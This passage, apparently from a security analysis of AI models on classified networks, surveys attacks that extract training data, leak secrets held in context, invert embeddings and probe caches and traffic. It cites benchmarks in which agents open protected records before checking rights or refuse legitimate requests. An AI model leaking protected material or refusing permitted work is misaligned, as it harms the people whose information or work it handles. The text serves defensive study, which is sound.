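The settings differed from model to model, so the table doesn't rank the vendors. Most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that an open model had reproduced in earlier work. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but that doesn't show whether the remaining chapters are in the weights. All four models are old now, but an agency that relied on refusals to protect trained-in secrets would be using the same kind of safeguard that garbled capitals defeated.

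Counting only exact matches understates the risk of a model revealing secrets, because classification protects information rather than wording. A paragraph that gives a radar's range is still Secret if a comma is missing. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model writes anything within a few tokens of the target. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early open model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact continuation. Including two close variants raised the total to 35.8%.

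Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible, since there are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens of a 50-token suffix. Random sampling can estimate the total, but at the 0.1% level it needs about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search instead. At each step the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the best 20 results. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the target. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the risk, because the search may miss near-matches but never counts a false one. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

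For 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested, a 32-billion-parameter open model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing the text exactly. The share rose to 2.57% for near-exact matches. For a few passages, the chance of an exact match was zero but the chance of a near-exact match was above 85%.

Beam search needs little enough computation to make scoring every passage practical. If the invented agency cuts each of the compartment's 2,000 documents into 20 passages, it has 40,000 passages to check. Beam search would take as much computation as generating 800,000 samples, while random sampling would need four billion samples. But counting changed tokens is a crude way to measure a leak. One wrong digit makes a grid reference useless but barely changes the count, and a perfect paraphrase counts as no match.

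Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for outputs that copy the meaning of training examples, even if the wording differs. They prompted an open model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which developers introduce late in training. When they compared 100,000 outputs with the model's 939,000 fine-tuning examples letter by letter, almost nothing seemed to match. They found far more near-copies by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and they estimate that letter-by-letter matching undercounts near-copies at least tenfold. One output reproduced an arithmetic problem from the training set with the same question, answer and worked solution, but with different wrong multiple-choice options.

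An accreditor would worry more about this attack than about the book experiments, because it needs no prefix and recovers fine-tuning data, which is where an agency's secrets would be. The attack requires control over the raw input to the model, which users of a closed commercial service don't normally have, but the invented agency's server administrators would.

### Memorized or merely predictable

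A model that finishes a sentence correctly may have memorized it or simply predicted it well, and researchers disagree about how strongly a correct completion indicates memorization. Some studies have counted very short matches as extraction, or matches from prompts that already contained most of the answer. Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorization, because models can complete real text that never appeared word for word in their training data.

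Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reply to both camps in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a matched comparison. They run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, and call a training passage memorized only if it scores higher than the unseen text. The comparison exposes weak methods. One method, which searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, drew out a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. This undercuts the method's success with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which had looked like proof of memorization.

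The larger test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before an open model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which counted as false positives. So about 24% of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single newer passage that contained older text.

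The skeptics therefore have a good case about short strings. A ship's name and a date come to roughly ten tokens, so an assistant that produces them has not necessarily leaked anything from training. Their case is weak for long passages, where chance matches are very rare. Cooper and colleagues add that the supposedly unseen text in the skeptics' experiments can contain near-copies of training text.

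The comparison also shows that a model can memorize far more than anyone could extract. To test how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, had memorized, the researchers used a later novel by the same author as the unseen text. The model gave the most predictable passage of the later novel a probability of about 10⁻²¹. With that as the threshold, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable word for word within 100,000 queries. Extracting a passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. The researchers found essentially no memorization of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

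An accreditor can run this comparison under better conditions than the researchers had, because the agency knows exactly what it trained on. It could hold back 100 randomly chosen compartment documents from training and use them as the unseen text. Canaries are also useful because the testers know how often each one occurred. With $N$ held-back passages, the lowest false-alarm rate the test can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, which is about 1% if the testers take one passage from each of 100 documents.

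The test controls false alarms, but an accreditor worries mostly about missed leaks. A passage that scores no higher than the unseen text may still be in the weights, where a prompt that nobody tried could extract it. Copyright plaintiffs have to prove that the model memorized their work, but an agency that wants to lower the label on its weights has to show that the model didn't memorize the secrets, which a clean result from this test can't do.

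### From a famous book to a secret seen once

*Harry Potter* is close to the worst case for memorization, because copies, extracts and quotations are all over the web and anyone can supply the opening line. A secret paragraph might exist in only one file, and a person who can type its first 50 tokens has probably read the rest. The recovery rates for bestsellers therefore greatly overstate the risk for a typical secret document. The formula for the number of queries still applies unchanged, and refusals are still weak protection.

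Some habits of government offices raise the risk again. An important fact usually appears in several files, such as the draft, the final report, the director's summary and the next month's update. If ten documents mention it and fine-tuning goes over the collection three times, the model trains on that fact 30 times. Official documents also begin in standard ways, so an attacker who knows the format of a weekly report can write a plausible opening without having seen that week's issue. An analyst who works on a related subject can add some of the right names.

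A model can also leak secrets without an attacker and without repeating its training text word for word. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on its pay policies. An employee outside the personnel department might learn those policies from a paraphrase in an ordinary conversation, because training is meant to make the model absorb what its documents have in common. The extraction tests would mostly miss such a paraphrase.

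### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits by mathematics how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let $M$ be a training method that includes some randomness, let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $S$ be any set of possible trained models. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

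for every such $D$, $D'$ and $S$. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the trained model would look almost the same with or without the record. The term $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Ignoring $\delta$, the formula means that examining the model can change the odds an attacker assigns to a particular document having been in the training set by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 2$ that factor is about 7.4, so an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance the document was included could raise that estimate to at most 6.9%.

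Differentially private training computes the correction to the model that each record calls for, shrinks any correction above a fixed size, sums a large batch of them, and adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, from scratch. The batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, because noise has less effect on a larger batch. The guarantee was $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the team prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from roughly a million training passages, it detected no exact or approximate memorization.

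The price was high. The report compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

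The team estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. The biggest relative loss is in recalling facts. At least part of that loss is unavoidable, because a model can't reliably learn a fact that appears in only one record if no single record may influence the weights much. The hypothetical agency's analysts would want the model to know many such facts.

*VaultGemma* also warns against applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because the earlier training data stays exposed. This matters less to an agency whose base model was trained entirely on public text. It could apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its secrets, which would take a fraction of the compute needed to apply it throughout training.

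The harder limit is that the guarantee covers one record at a time. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Suppose the invented agency improves on this by guaranteeing $\varepsilon = 2$ for each whole document. If a fact appears in ten documents, we need to compare a training set that has all ten with one that has none. This means applying the formula once for each document removed, so the exponents add up to 20.

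| Documents that contain the fact | Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor by which an attacker's odds can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About 7 |
| 3 | 6 | About 400 |
| 5 | 10 | About 22,000 |
| 10 | 20 | About 485 million |

A factor of 485 million would turn a 1% suspicion into practical certainty. The allowance for failure also grows, from Google's $\delta$ of about one in nine billion to about 0.8% after ten steps.

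These figures are upper bounds, and the real leak may be far smaller. But an official who relies on a mathematical guarantee needs a low bound, and the bound is lowest for facts that only one document mentions. To bring the bound for the ten-document fact back to a factor of 7, the agency would have to train at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ per document, with much more noise. Bhatt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about company data and rejected differential privacy for it, because protecting large groups of related records would reduce the model's usefulness too much.

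### The options compared

The agency can choose among five approaches.

| Approach | What outsiders' model holds from the compartment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train on no secrets | Nothing | Every secret has to come through retrieval |
| One model or adapter per compartment | Nothing, if the server loads the right file | A file to train, label and guard for each combination of compartments |
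| One system whose knowledge depends on the user | Potentially everything, behind a barrier | No guarantee for the worst case |
| Private training | Traces, under a limit that loosens with repetition | A weaker model, especially on rare facts |
| Train on everything and label the weights accordingly | Outsiders get no model | 1,800 of the 2,000 analysts lose the assistant |

The last row follows from the high-water mark, and it applies by default to any agency that trains first and thinks about labels later.

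Bhatt and colleagues' corresponding rule for companies is that someone may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document it was tuned on. Microsoft applies this rule in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies tune models on their own files. The customer must choose a group of users and a set of documents such that everyone in the group may read everything in the set. The more documents the set includes, the fewer users can generally be in the group. Finding the combination with the most user-document pairs is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers' shortcut is to try each existing access list.

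In the invented agency, all 2,000 analysts may read the 98,000 plain Secret documents, which makes 196 million analyst-document pairs. The 200 insiders may read all 100,000 documents, which makes 20 million. The agency permits 196.4 million distinct pairs in total, so a model tuned on the plain Secret documents and open to all analysts covers 99.8% of them. Retrieval can give the insiders whatever they lose by leaving the compartment's 2,000 documents out of training.

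If the insiders can show that retrieval works badly for them, the agency can train an adapter for them. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, trained on chosen documents, that the server combines with a shared base model when it answers a particular user. The secrets stay in the adapter, so the base model needs no compartment label. Ordinary software picks the adapter by the user's group membership, and an assessor can test that software like any other access check. But a single wrong choice gives an outsider use of the whole adapter, which is a good reason to keep it on the insiders' own server.

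Several research groups want to avoid separate files by making one system behave differently for different users. *DOMBA* (2024) trains two models on documents from different access levels. For each token, it combines their probabilities with an average that can't rise far above the lower of the two. If only one model was trained on a secret, the other gives the secret's next token a low probability, so the combined probability stays low. The paper derives bounds on this exposure, but the method wouldn't suppress a fact that appears in both sets of documents.

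Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, control access inside one set of weights. They rewrite 84 of a small model's weight matrices so that the server can switch off part of each, to one of ten levels, and search for a combination that removes a subject for a given user. In their trial the subjects were hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. On new questions, the suppression was at most half as strong as on the questions used in the search, and for cybersecurity the effect reversed. Restrictions that did little harm separately could damage the model's fluency and other knowledge when combined for one user. The guarantees hold only on average over a set of questions, and the paper leaves the worst case, which is what matters for a compartment, as an open problem.

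*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate the knowledge covered by one permission from a model's general abilities without degrading the model. It proposes steering the model's internal calculations toward refusal instead, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models trained to respect user roles may seem to do so on small artificial datasets but fail on real data or detailed rules. All of these methods could be useful as a second barrier when every user is already allowed to read the data.

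The argument that a model's weights don't contain its training documents is a weak reason to avoid the strict label. Courts are considering a similar question in copyright cases, whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a German court that found a copy of song lyrics in ChatGPT's model and an English one that found no copy of the training pictures in an image generator. Lemley and Cooper expect American law to decide that weights contain a work only if extracting it is straightforward. That test suits copyright, where the harm comes mostly from outputs, but it suits secrets poorly because the difficulty of extraction depends on the attacks known so far. Someone who copies a file of weights today can attack it with better methods in ten years.

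The invented agency should therefore not train on any of the compartment's documents. It can tune on the plain Secret documents if a trial shows a clear gain over retrieval, but the weights must then stay on the Secret network. It should be cautious because training is hard to reverse. Methods for removing knowledge from weights tend to suppress it rather than erase it.

### Plans to train on classified data

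The invented agency should not train a model on its secrets, but the Pentagon is considering doing so on a far larger scale. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review cited a defense official in reporting that the department was discussing ways for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, commercial language models had until then answered questions about classified material without learning from it. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights, and would take place in accredited data centers on copies of the companies' models. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The official said the Pentagon would first test the models'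 performance on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

The argument for training on secrets is that the model might give better answers. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that it could be more accurate about situations that resemble past events that never became public. Retrieval could also supply reports of those events, so the case for training depends on how much better the trained model is than one that uses retrieval. A trial on unclassified satellite images can measure part of that gain, but it can't measure what a model tuned on real secrets would leak.

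Ownership of the data doesn't settle who keeps the trained weights, what label they carry, or which compartments may share one model. A company that kept a copy of the weights would hold whatever the model had memorized, even if no employee ever opened a document. An official authorizing one of these data centers should get written answers to these questions before the first classified file goes in, and ask for a separate copy of the model for each set of compartments.

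Commercial models already run on classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the Defense Department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael told journalists the earlier reliance on a single model had been a mistake.

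The department would have found it harder to change models if it had trained its secrets into the old one. It can use the same document index with a new model, but it can't simply transfer knowledge from one vendor's weights to another's. It would have had to repeat the training on each new model, test each one for leaks, and guard or destroy every copy of the old weights.

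## Keeping one user's secrets from another

If the agency does not train its model on the compartment's documents, compartment text can reach an answer only through the context. To try to protect that text, the agency can have software check the user's rights before filling the context, have a filter inspect the finished answer, or use standing instructions to tell the model what to withhold. Many products combine these methods. Of the three, assessors can test only the rights check the way they already test access controls.

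### Where to apply the permission rule

Search software ranks passages by how closely they match the question, whoever is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write down the condition that ranking leaves out. When a user $u$ asks a question $q$ of a collection $D$, a secure search returns only

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \;\wedge\; P(u, d) = \text{permit}\}$$

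where $\theta$ is the lowest acceptable relevance and $P$ is the permission rule. In their tests on a system shared by several customers, searches without $P$ brought back another customer's data in 98 to 100% of probes. Adding $P$ stopped the leakage at negligible cost in speed.

Engineers can apply $P$ at different times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the usual choices. Each would work as follows when an outsider asks the invented assistant about a subject close to compartment K.

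| Method | What happens to the compartment's passages | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | The outsider's search runs on an index that doesn't contain them | Strong, for the most sensitive material |
| Filter during the search | The database skips every passage tagged K | Adequate if someone ensures that the tags are right |
| Filter after the search | The database returns its ten best passages, and other software drops those tagged K | Insufficient alone |

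Filtering after the search is the easiest to build, but forbidden text leaves the database before anything stops it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cites a measurement in which this happened in 86.1% of queries. One programming mistake can then pass the text on to the user. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such mistakes and found leaks in 0.2% of 1,000 queries. If the 1,800 outsiders ask 18,000 questions a day, that rate would produce 36 leaks a day.

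Filtering passages after the search also makes answers worse. If the ten best passages all belong to K, a user without access to K gets nothing, even though the eleventh was open to everyone. The software can fetch extra passages, but how many it needs depends on the question and the user.

Moving the filter into the database helps, but some databases still apply it late. To save time, PostgreSQL sometimes finds every matching row and then discards those the user may not see. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) used the timing of such queries to recover hidden data. A query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, so the user can find out whether the row exists. An attacker can find a hidden serial number among a million possibilities after 20 answers, by asking each time whether it lies in the lower half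 of the remaining range. By combining conditions, the attacker can rebuild whole rows. *Beyond Similarity Search* found no leaks with PostgreSQL's row filtering, but it counted forbidden results and did not measure delays.

Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text-search programs, leaked information through their relevance scores, which they compute from statistics on all documents, including those hidden from the user. Espiritu works for MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but other researchers had already reported the timing flaw. PostgreSQL can apply the permission rule first, but then it often has to read the whole table for each query. An analyst typing into a chat window has much less control over the queries than these attackers had, unless the assistant writes database queries on request.

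These leaks are another reason for the invented agency to give insiders a separate installation. Passages that are not in the outsiders' index can't slow outsiders' searches or change their rankings. The usual objection is duplication, but a second copy of the embeddings for all 98,000 plain Secret documents takes only about 8 gigabytes, at 20 passages per document and about 4 kilobytes per embedding. Alternatively, an insider's search can query both indexes and merge the results.

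### Why an assessor can test this check

The permission check is ordinary code with few inputs. The invented agency has two kinds of analyst and two kinds of document, so there are four cases to test, and the check must refuse only one. A tester can also run all 3.6 million forbidden pairs of analyst and document through it. The tester can then record the exact context the software builds for each outsider's question and search it for canaries, and none of these tests depends on how the model behaves.

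In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) tested an assistant that remembers conversations with many people. The software stored each item with a list of the people present when the assistant learned it, and admitted the item to the context only if everyone now present was on that list. Across 10,000 simulated histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts. Without the check, 82% of contexts contained at least one. The checked system also found more of the facts users were entitled to, because other people's facts no longer took up places in the results. The guarantee assumes that the system identifies everyone correctly and that no path to the model bypasses the check, so an assessor should test those two assumptions hardest.

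A filter on finished answers can't rely on a fixed list of cases, because it must recognize a secret in any wording. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested one that blanks out any run of eight words matching a protected document. It reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. The filter also can't determine whether a sentence about a freighter came from a compartment report or a newspaper. Bhatt and colleagues make the same criticism of commercial products that scan for sensitive text.

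Published results make these defenses look better than they are. Of the 118 papers in the survey, 108 reported an improvement, but only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers. A vendor's figure for blocked leaks means little unless the vendor also describes how hard the testers tried to extract secrets.

### How a correct check still lets secrets out

The check enforces whatever the tags and membership lists contain, so it doesn't catch errors in them. If the indexing job loses the tag on 1% of the compartment's 40,000 passages, 400 passages are open to 1,800 outsiders, even though every test of the code succeeds. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe one defense that leaked again when researchers corrupted 5 to 10% of the labels. An assessor should therefore compare the tags on a sample of passages with the original documents. The indexing job should also reject untagged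 documents instead of treating them as plain Secret.

Permissions can also become outdated. If the software copies K's membership list every night, an analyst who leaves the compartment in the morning can query it for the rest of the day. The delay is worse if the index stores the names of permitted readers on each passage, because one departure then means correcting 40,000 entries. A better design tags passages with the compartment and looks up the analyst's membership at every question. Reopening a saved conversation should trigger the same lookup, since the old passages may still be in it.

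Some documents are open to everyone only because nobody restricted them. A sensitive memo in a shared folder was fairly safe when people had to guess its title to find it, but an assistant that searches by meaning will find it for anyone who asks about the subject. The permission check will correctly allow this. Before launch, the agency should log in as an ordinary analyst, ask about its most sensitive subjects, and fix the permissions on any documents that should have been restricted.

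The assistant can also mislabel what it writes. If it saves a summary of an insider's conversation without the K tag, later searches treat the summary as plain Secret. In Liu's memory system, only people who can read every source can read the summary. For example, if 2,000 people can read one document and 200 of them can read another, those 200 can read a summary of both. This is Denning's join of labels, expressed as a list of readers. An exception that lets one more person see a source does not carry over to summaries of it.

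The person asking may also not be the only reader. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the software should check the rights of everyone in the exchange. If an insider asks the assistant to draft a reply to an outsider's email, checking only the insider's rights would let passages from the compartment into the draft. The assistant should retrieve only passages the outsider is allowed to see.

In January 2026, Microsoft's Copilot assistant was summarizing emails marked confidential from users' sent and draft folders, although a rule was supposed to keep labeled emails away from it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the company blamed a code error and began releasing a fix in early February. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that Microsoft maintained no unauthorized access occurred.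 If so, the check on who may read a message worked, but the check on whether the assistant may process it failed. A classified system needs both checks, because text that an analyst is allowed to read can still end up in a log that other people read.

### Asking the model to keep a secret

An instruction such as "do not reveal compartment material to outsiders" matters only if the model has that material in its context while serving an outsider. Models follow such instructions well enough to pass a casual test. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, and all of them refused every direct request for it. They then asked the models for ordinary, unrelated text and trained a small model to guess the number from the replies. The small model recovered four-digit secrets from Claude Opus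 4.6 in 82% of cases and from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44%. Blind guessing would succeed once in 10,000 tries.

The proposed explanation is that a model avoids the value it is guarding, and anyone who knows how the model normally writes can notice the gap. Longer warnings made the leak worse. When the instruction to Claude Opus 4.6 grew from one terse line to a detailed policy, the share of digits recovered rose from about 5%, below chance, to 64%. The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the instruction names the protected value. Two of the eight models never leaked above chance at four digits or more. Still, an administrator who adds "never discuss the northern radar project" to every outsider's prompt, as in the earlier example, names the secret in just the way the attack requires.

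Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found that models can also leak a secret word through the stories they write. They gave models a word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story, but a second model given the word and two stories could pick the right story up to 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One model hiding "lighthouse" wrote about an old man polishing a great lens. When the models were told to avoid every association with the word, most stories strayed so far from it that guessers picked the wrong one, and reversing the guesses recovered much of the signal. Short jokes leaked nothing and formal essays leaked little for most models, so a rigid report format is probably safer than free prose.

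Other failures come from the model's judgment about who may know what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models serving several users with different rights and found that the models broke privacy rules more often as conversations went on. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* found that, among models that answer database questions, those that leaked less also refused more legitimate requests. Using a model to decide access has no clear advantage. *ARBITER* (2025), a permission filter built on a language model, was right 85% of the time, and the survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues reports that a plain fixed filter did better.

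Newer models still make these mistakes. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested agents on 100 office tasks, each with an authorized and an unauthorized version. An agent passed only if it did the work in the first version and caused no harm in the second. The best of 11 configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. In 78.3% of violations, the agent opened a protected record before checking whether the requester could see it, though it sometimes went on to refuse correctly. The two Gemini 4 configurations made this mistake in about a third of unauthorized cases. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did, but they refused 31.8% to 45.2% of legitimate requests.

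Telling the agents which checks to perform raised success to between 97 and 100% on a separate set of tasks with protected records. These instructions are easy to add and worth including. But if the server blocks unauthorized access, protection doesn't depend on the agent remembering to check, and the record stays out of the context, the log and the cache.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* why better instructions may never be enough if the model decides what to disclose by reading a conversation, since the attacker can write part of that conversation. In one of their attacks, an outsider asks an agent to tidy a list that mixes true and invented facts about a patient. By deleting the invented ones, the agent confirms the rest without writing anything about the patient. Another attack presents the request as joint work on a shared document.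 Moving the check into code that intercepts every outgoing message reduced that attack's leak rate from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The code still relies on a model to judge whether a message draws on protected records, but it is a separate model that the attacker can't talk to.

The invented agency's rule is that the model's context may contain only information the user is allowed to read. Secrecy instructions can then be used to remind the model how to mark information in sessions with insiders, where a lapse would do less harm.

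### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings need the same label as their passages because attackers can sometimes turn them back into text. An attacker trains a model to guess a text from its embedding. The attacker then embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, corrects the guess, and repeats.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied this method to current commercial embedding models. From one OpenAI model's embeddings, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence. The agency's passages would be much longer, so exact recovery would be rarer, but an attacker who wants a ship's name doesn't need the whole passage.

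The attacker also needs to learn how the embedding model works. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every published attack requires either access to that model or some texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker on the agency's network can easily get one of these if the model is publicly available, or if the search service returns embeddings to anyone who sends it text.

Adding random noise to the stored embeddings is a common defense and barely affects search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) undermines it by training a program to remove the noise before recovering the text, without ever seeing a clean embedding. Encryption that preserves distances between embeddings protects the text better than noise does. In one experiment cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues, it reduced a score for the similarity between recovered and original text from 83 to 12. Because the score is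 still above zero, this kind of encryption doesn't justify a lower label for the index.

The index also complicates cleaning up after a spill. If someone loads a Top Secret report onto the Secret network, an administrator can delete it from search results, but its embeddings may remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, then read the underlying file and found all 500 embeddings intact. Such databases mark entries as deleted without removing them, because removal would disrupt the links that make search fast. The researchers recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from deleted entries about living people. They recovered almost nothing from hospital notes full of shorthand, which the decoding program had not learned to read. Government reports might be protected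 in the same way until someone trains a decoder on similar ones.

One proposed fix is to encrypt embeddings and destroy the key on deletion. This reduced recovery of the deleted data to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. It also covers backup copies, provided that no backup contains the key and that the system erases the key from the disk, which an ordinary database deletion may not do. The alternative is to rebuild the index without the spilled report and destroy the old files, which is slower but easier to explain to an auditor.

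### What a fast reply reveals

A model server can save its intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt in a key-value cache, so that later prompts with the same beginning can reuse them. Attackers can use this cache to test guesses about another user's prompt, because the reply starts sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached. The attacker sends a guess, times the start of the reply, and extends the guess a little each time it proves right.

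*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes three published attacks that rebuilt other users' prompts this way, each with a 100% success rate. The attacks work because the server identifies cached computation only by its text and reuses it for anyone who sends the same text.

In the invented deployment, an outsider might suspect that the compartment is watching a particular freighter. If the software puts the question before the retrieved passages in the prompt, the outsider can ask which ports a ship has visited since March, repeat the question with 500 different ship names, and see which name gets a faster response. If the passages come first, the outsider's prompt will usually differ from the insider's before it reaches the question, which defeats the attack. But a developer could change that order at any time for reasons unrelated to security.

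The server can prevent this by mixing a secret value belonging to the authenticated user into the identifier of each cache entry, so that another user's identical text no longer matches. This reduces reuse, which means slower replies or more hardware, although *Governing the KV Cache* reports a variant that keeps reuse across users. The agency can get most of the benefit by separating the cache by session label, with one part for sessions working in K and another for everything else. The server would then compute the standing instructions twice instead of once. Analysts with the same label could still probe one another's questions, which is acceptable only if the agency doesn't treat those questions as need-to-know. A cache of whole answers needs the same separation more urgently, since a mistake there reveals the answer itself.

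Arceo and Narsing and Liu all exclude timing leaks from their guarantees, so a system can pass every test of its retrieval filter and still reveal through timing what insiders ask.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Assistants usually send an answer a few words at a time as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the gap before the next one, and these vary with the content. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained programs to infer the topic of a conversation from these patterns alone, even for services that group several tokens in a packet. For many of the 28 models tested, the program found 5 to 20% of the conversations on one sensitive topic with no false alarms.

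Later, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tried the harder task of sorting prompts into general categories. It reached 67.37% accuracy from the responses' traffic and 51.68% from the requests' traffic. Timing was the most informative single feature. An observer could not read a compartment report this way, but could learn that an office that normally studies fishing had begun to ask about missile fuel.

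The people who can watch traffic on the invented network are its administrators, most of whom don't belong to K. The agency can pad packets to a standard size, add dummy packets, or send the text in larger batches. *Whisper Leak* found that each of these reduced the leak but none removed it. Holding back the answer until it is complete hides the timing but not the length, and at 50 tokens a second an analyst would wait eight seconds for a 400-token answer. Government networks also have an older method that works for any application. Encryption equipment on a dedicated line can transmit constantly, sending filler when there is no data, so that an observer sees the same stream at all times. This protects the line between two sites but not the traffic inside the building.

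### What confidential computing proves

An agency that rents servers has to admit the cloud company's administrators to K or keep them out of the memory of the machine that runs the model. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that keeps them out by having the processor encrypt the memory of a protected virtual machine with keys that the host's software never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's version extends this protection to the graphics processors and the links between them, so it covers prompts, generated text, the key-value cache and the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown from confidential computing of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

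Remote attestation lets the agency check this from a distance. When the protected machine starts, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The agency compares the measurement with that of the version its assessors tested, and sends no data if they differ. If the vendor of a rented model quietly replaced the software, the measurement would change. The agency should confirm that the measurement covers the model's weights as well as the program that loads them, because otherwise the vendor could still change the model undetected.

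The attestation signature proves which software started and on what type of hardware, but not that the software works correctly. An assistant with a broken permission check still produces a valid attestation, and then leaks compartment text to people outside the compartment even though its memory is encrypted. Memory encryption also doesn't protect answers and log entries once they leave the machine, and it doesn't hide response times or packet sizes.

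The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Because the processor encrypts the same data at the same address identically each time, they could work out secret keys, including the ones Intel machines use to sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the team showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's version of this protection. Intel and AMD don't promise that these products will stop attacks by someone with physical access.

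An accreditor can accept attestation as good evidence that remote administrators have not tampered with a server, but should also ask who can physically open it. In a guarded government facility with cleared repair staff, that may be only a few known people. In an ordinary commercial data center, a machine that someone has physically tampered with could still produce a valid signature.

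## Handling text that may contain hostile instructions

A permission check decides which passages may enter an analyst's session, but it doesn't examine what those passages tell the model to do. An analyst may be entitled to read a captured email in which the author has planted an instruction for the assistant. If the model obeys it, the attacker can act with the analyst's rights, an attack known as prompt injection. The invented agency is unusually exposed because intelligence analysts spend much of their time reading text by people who wish the agency harm.

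### Why a model obeys the wrong text

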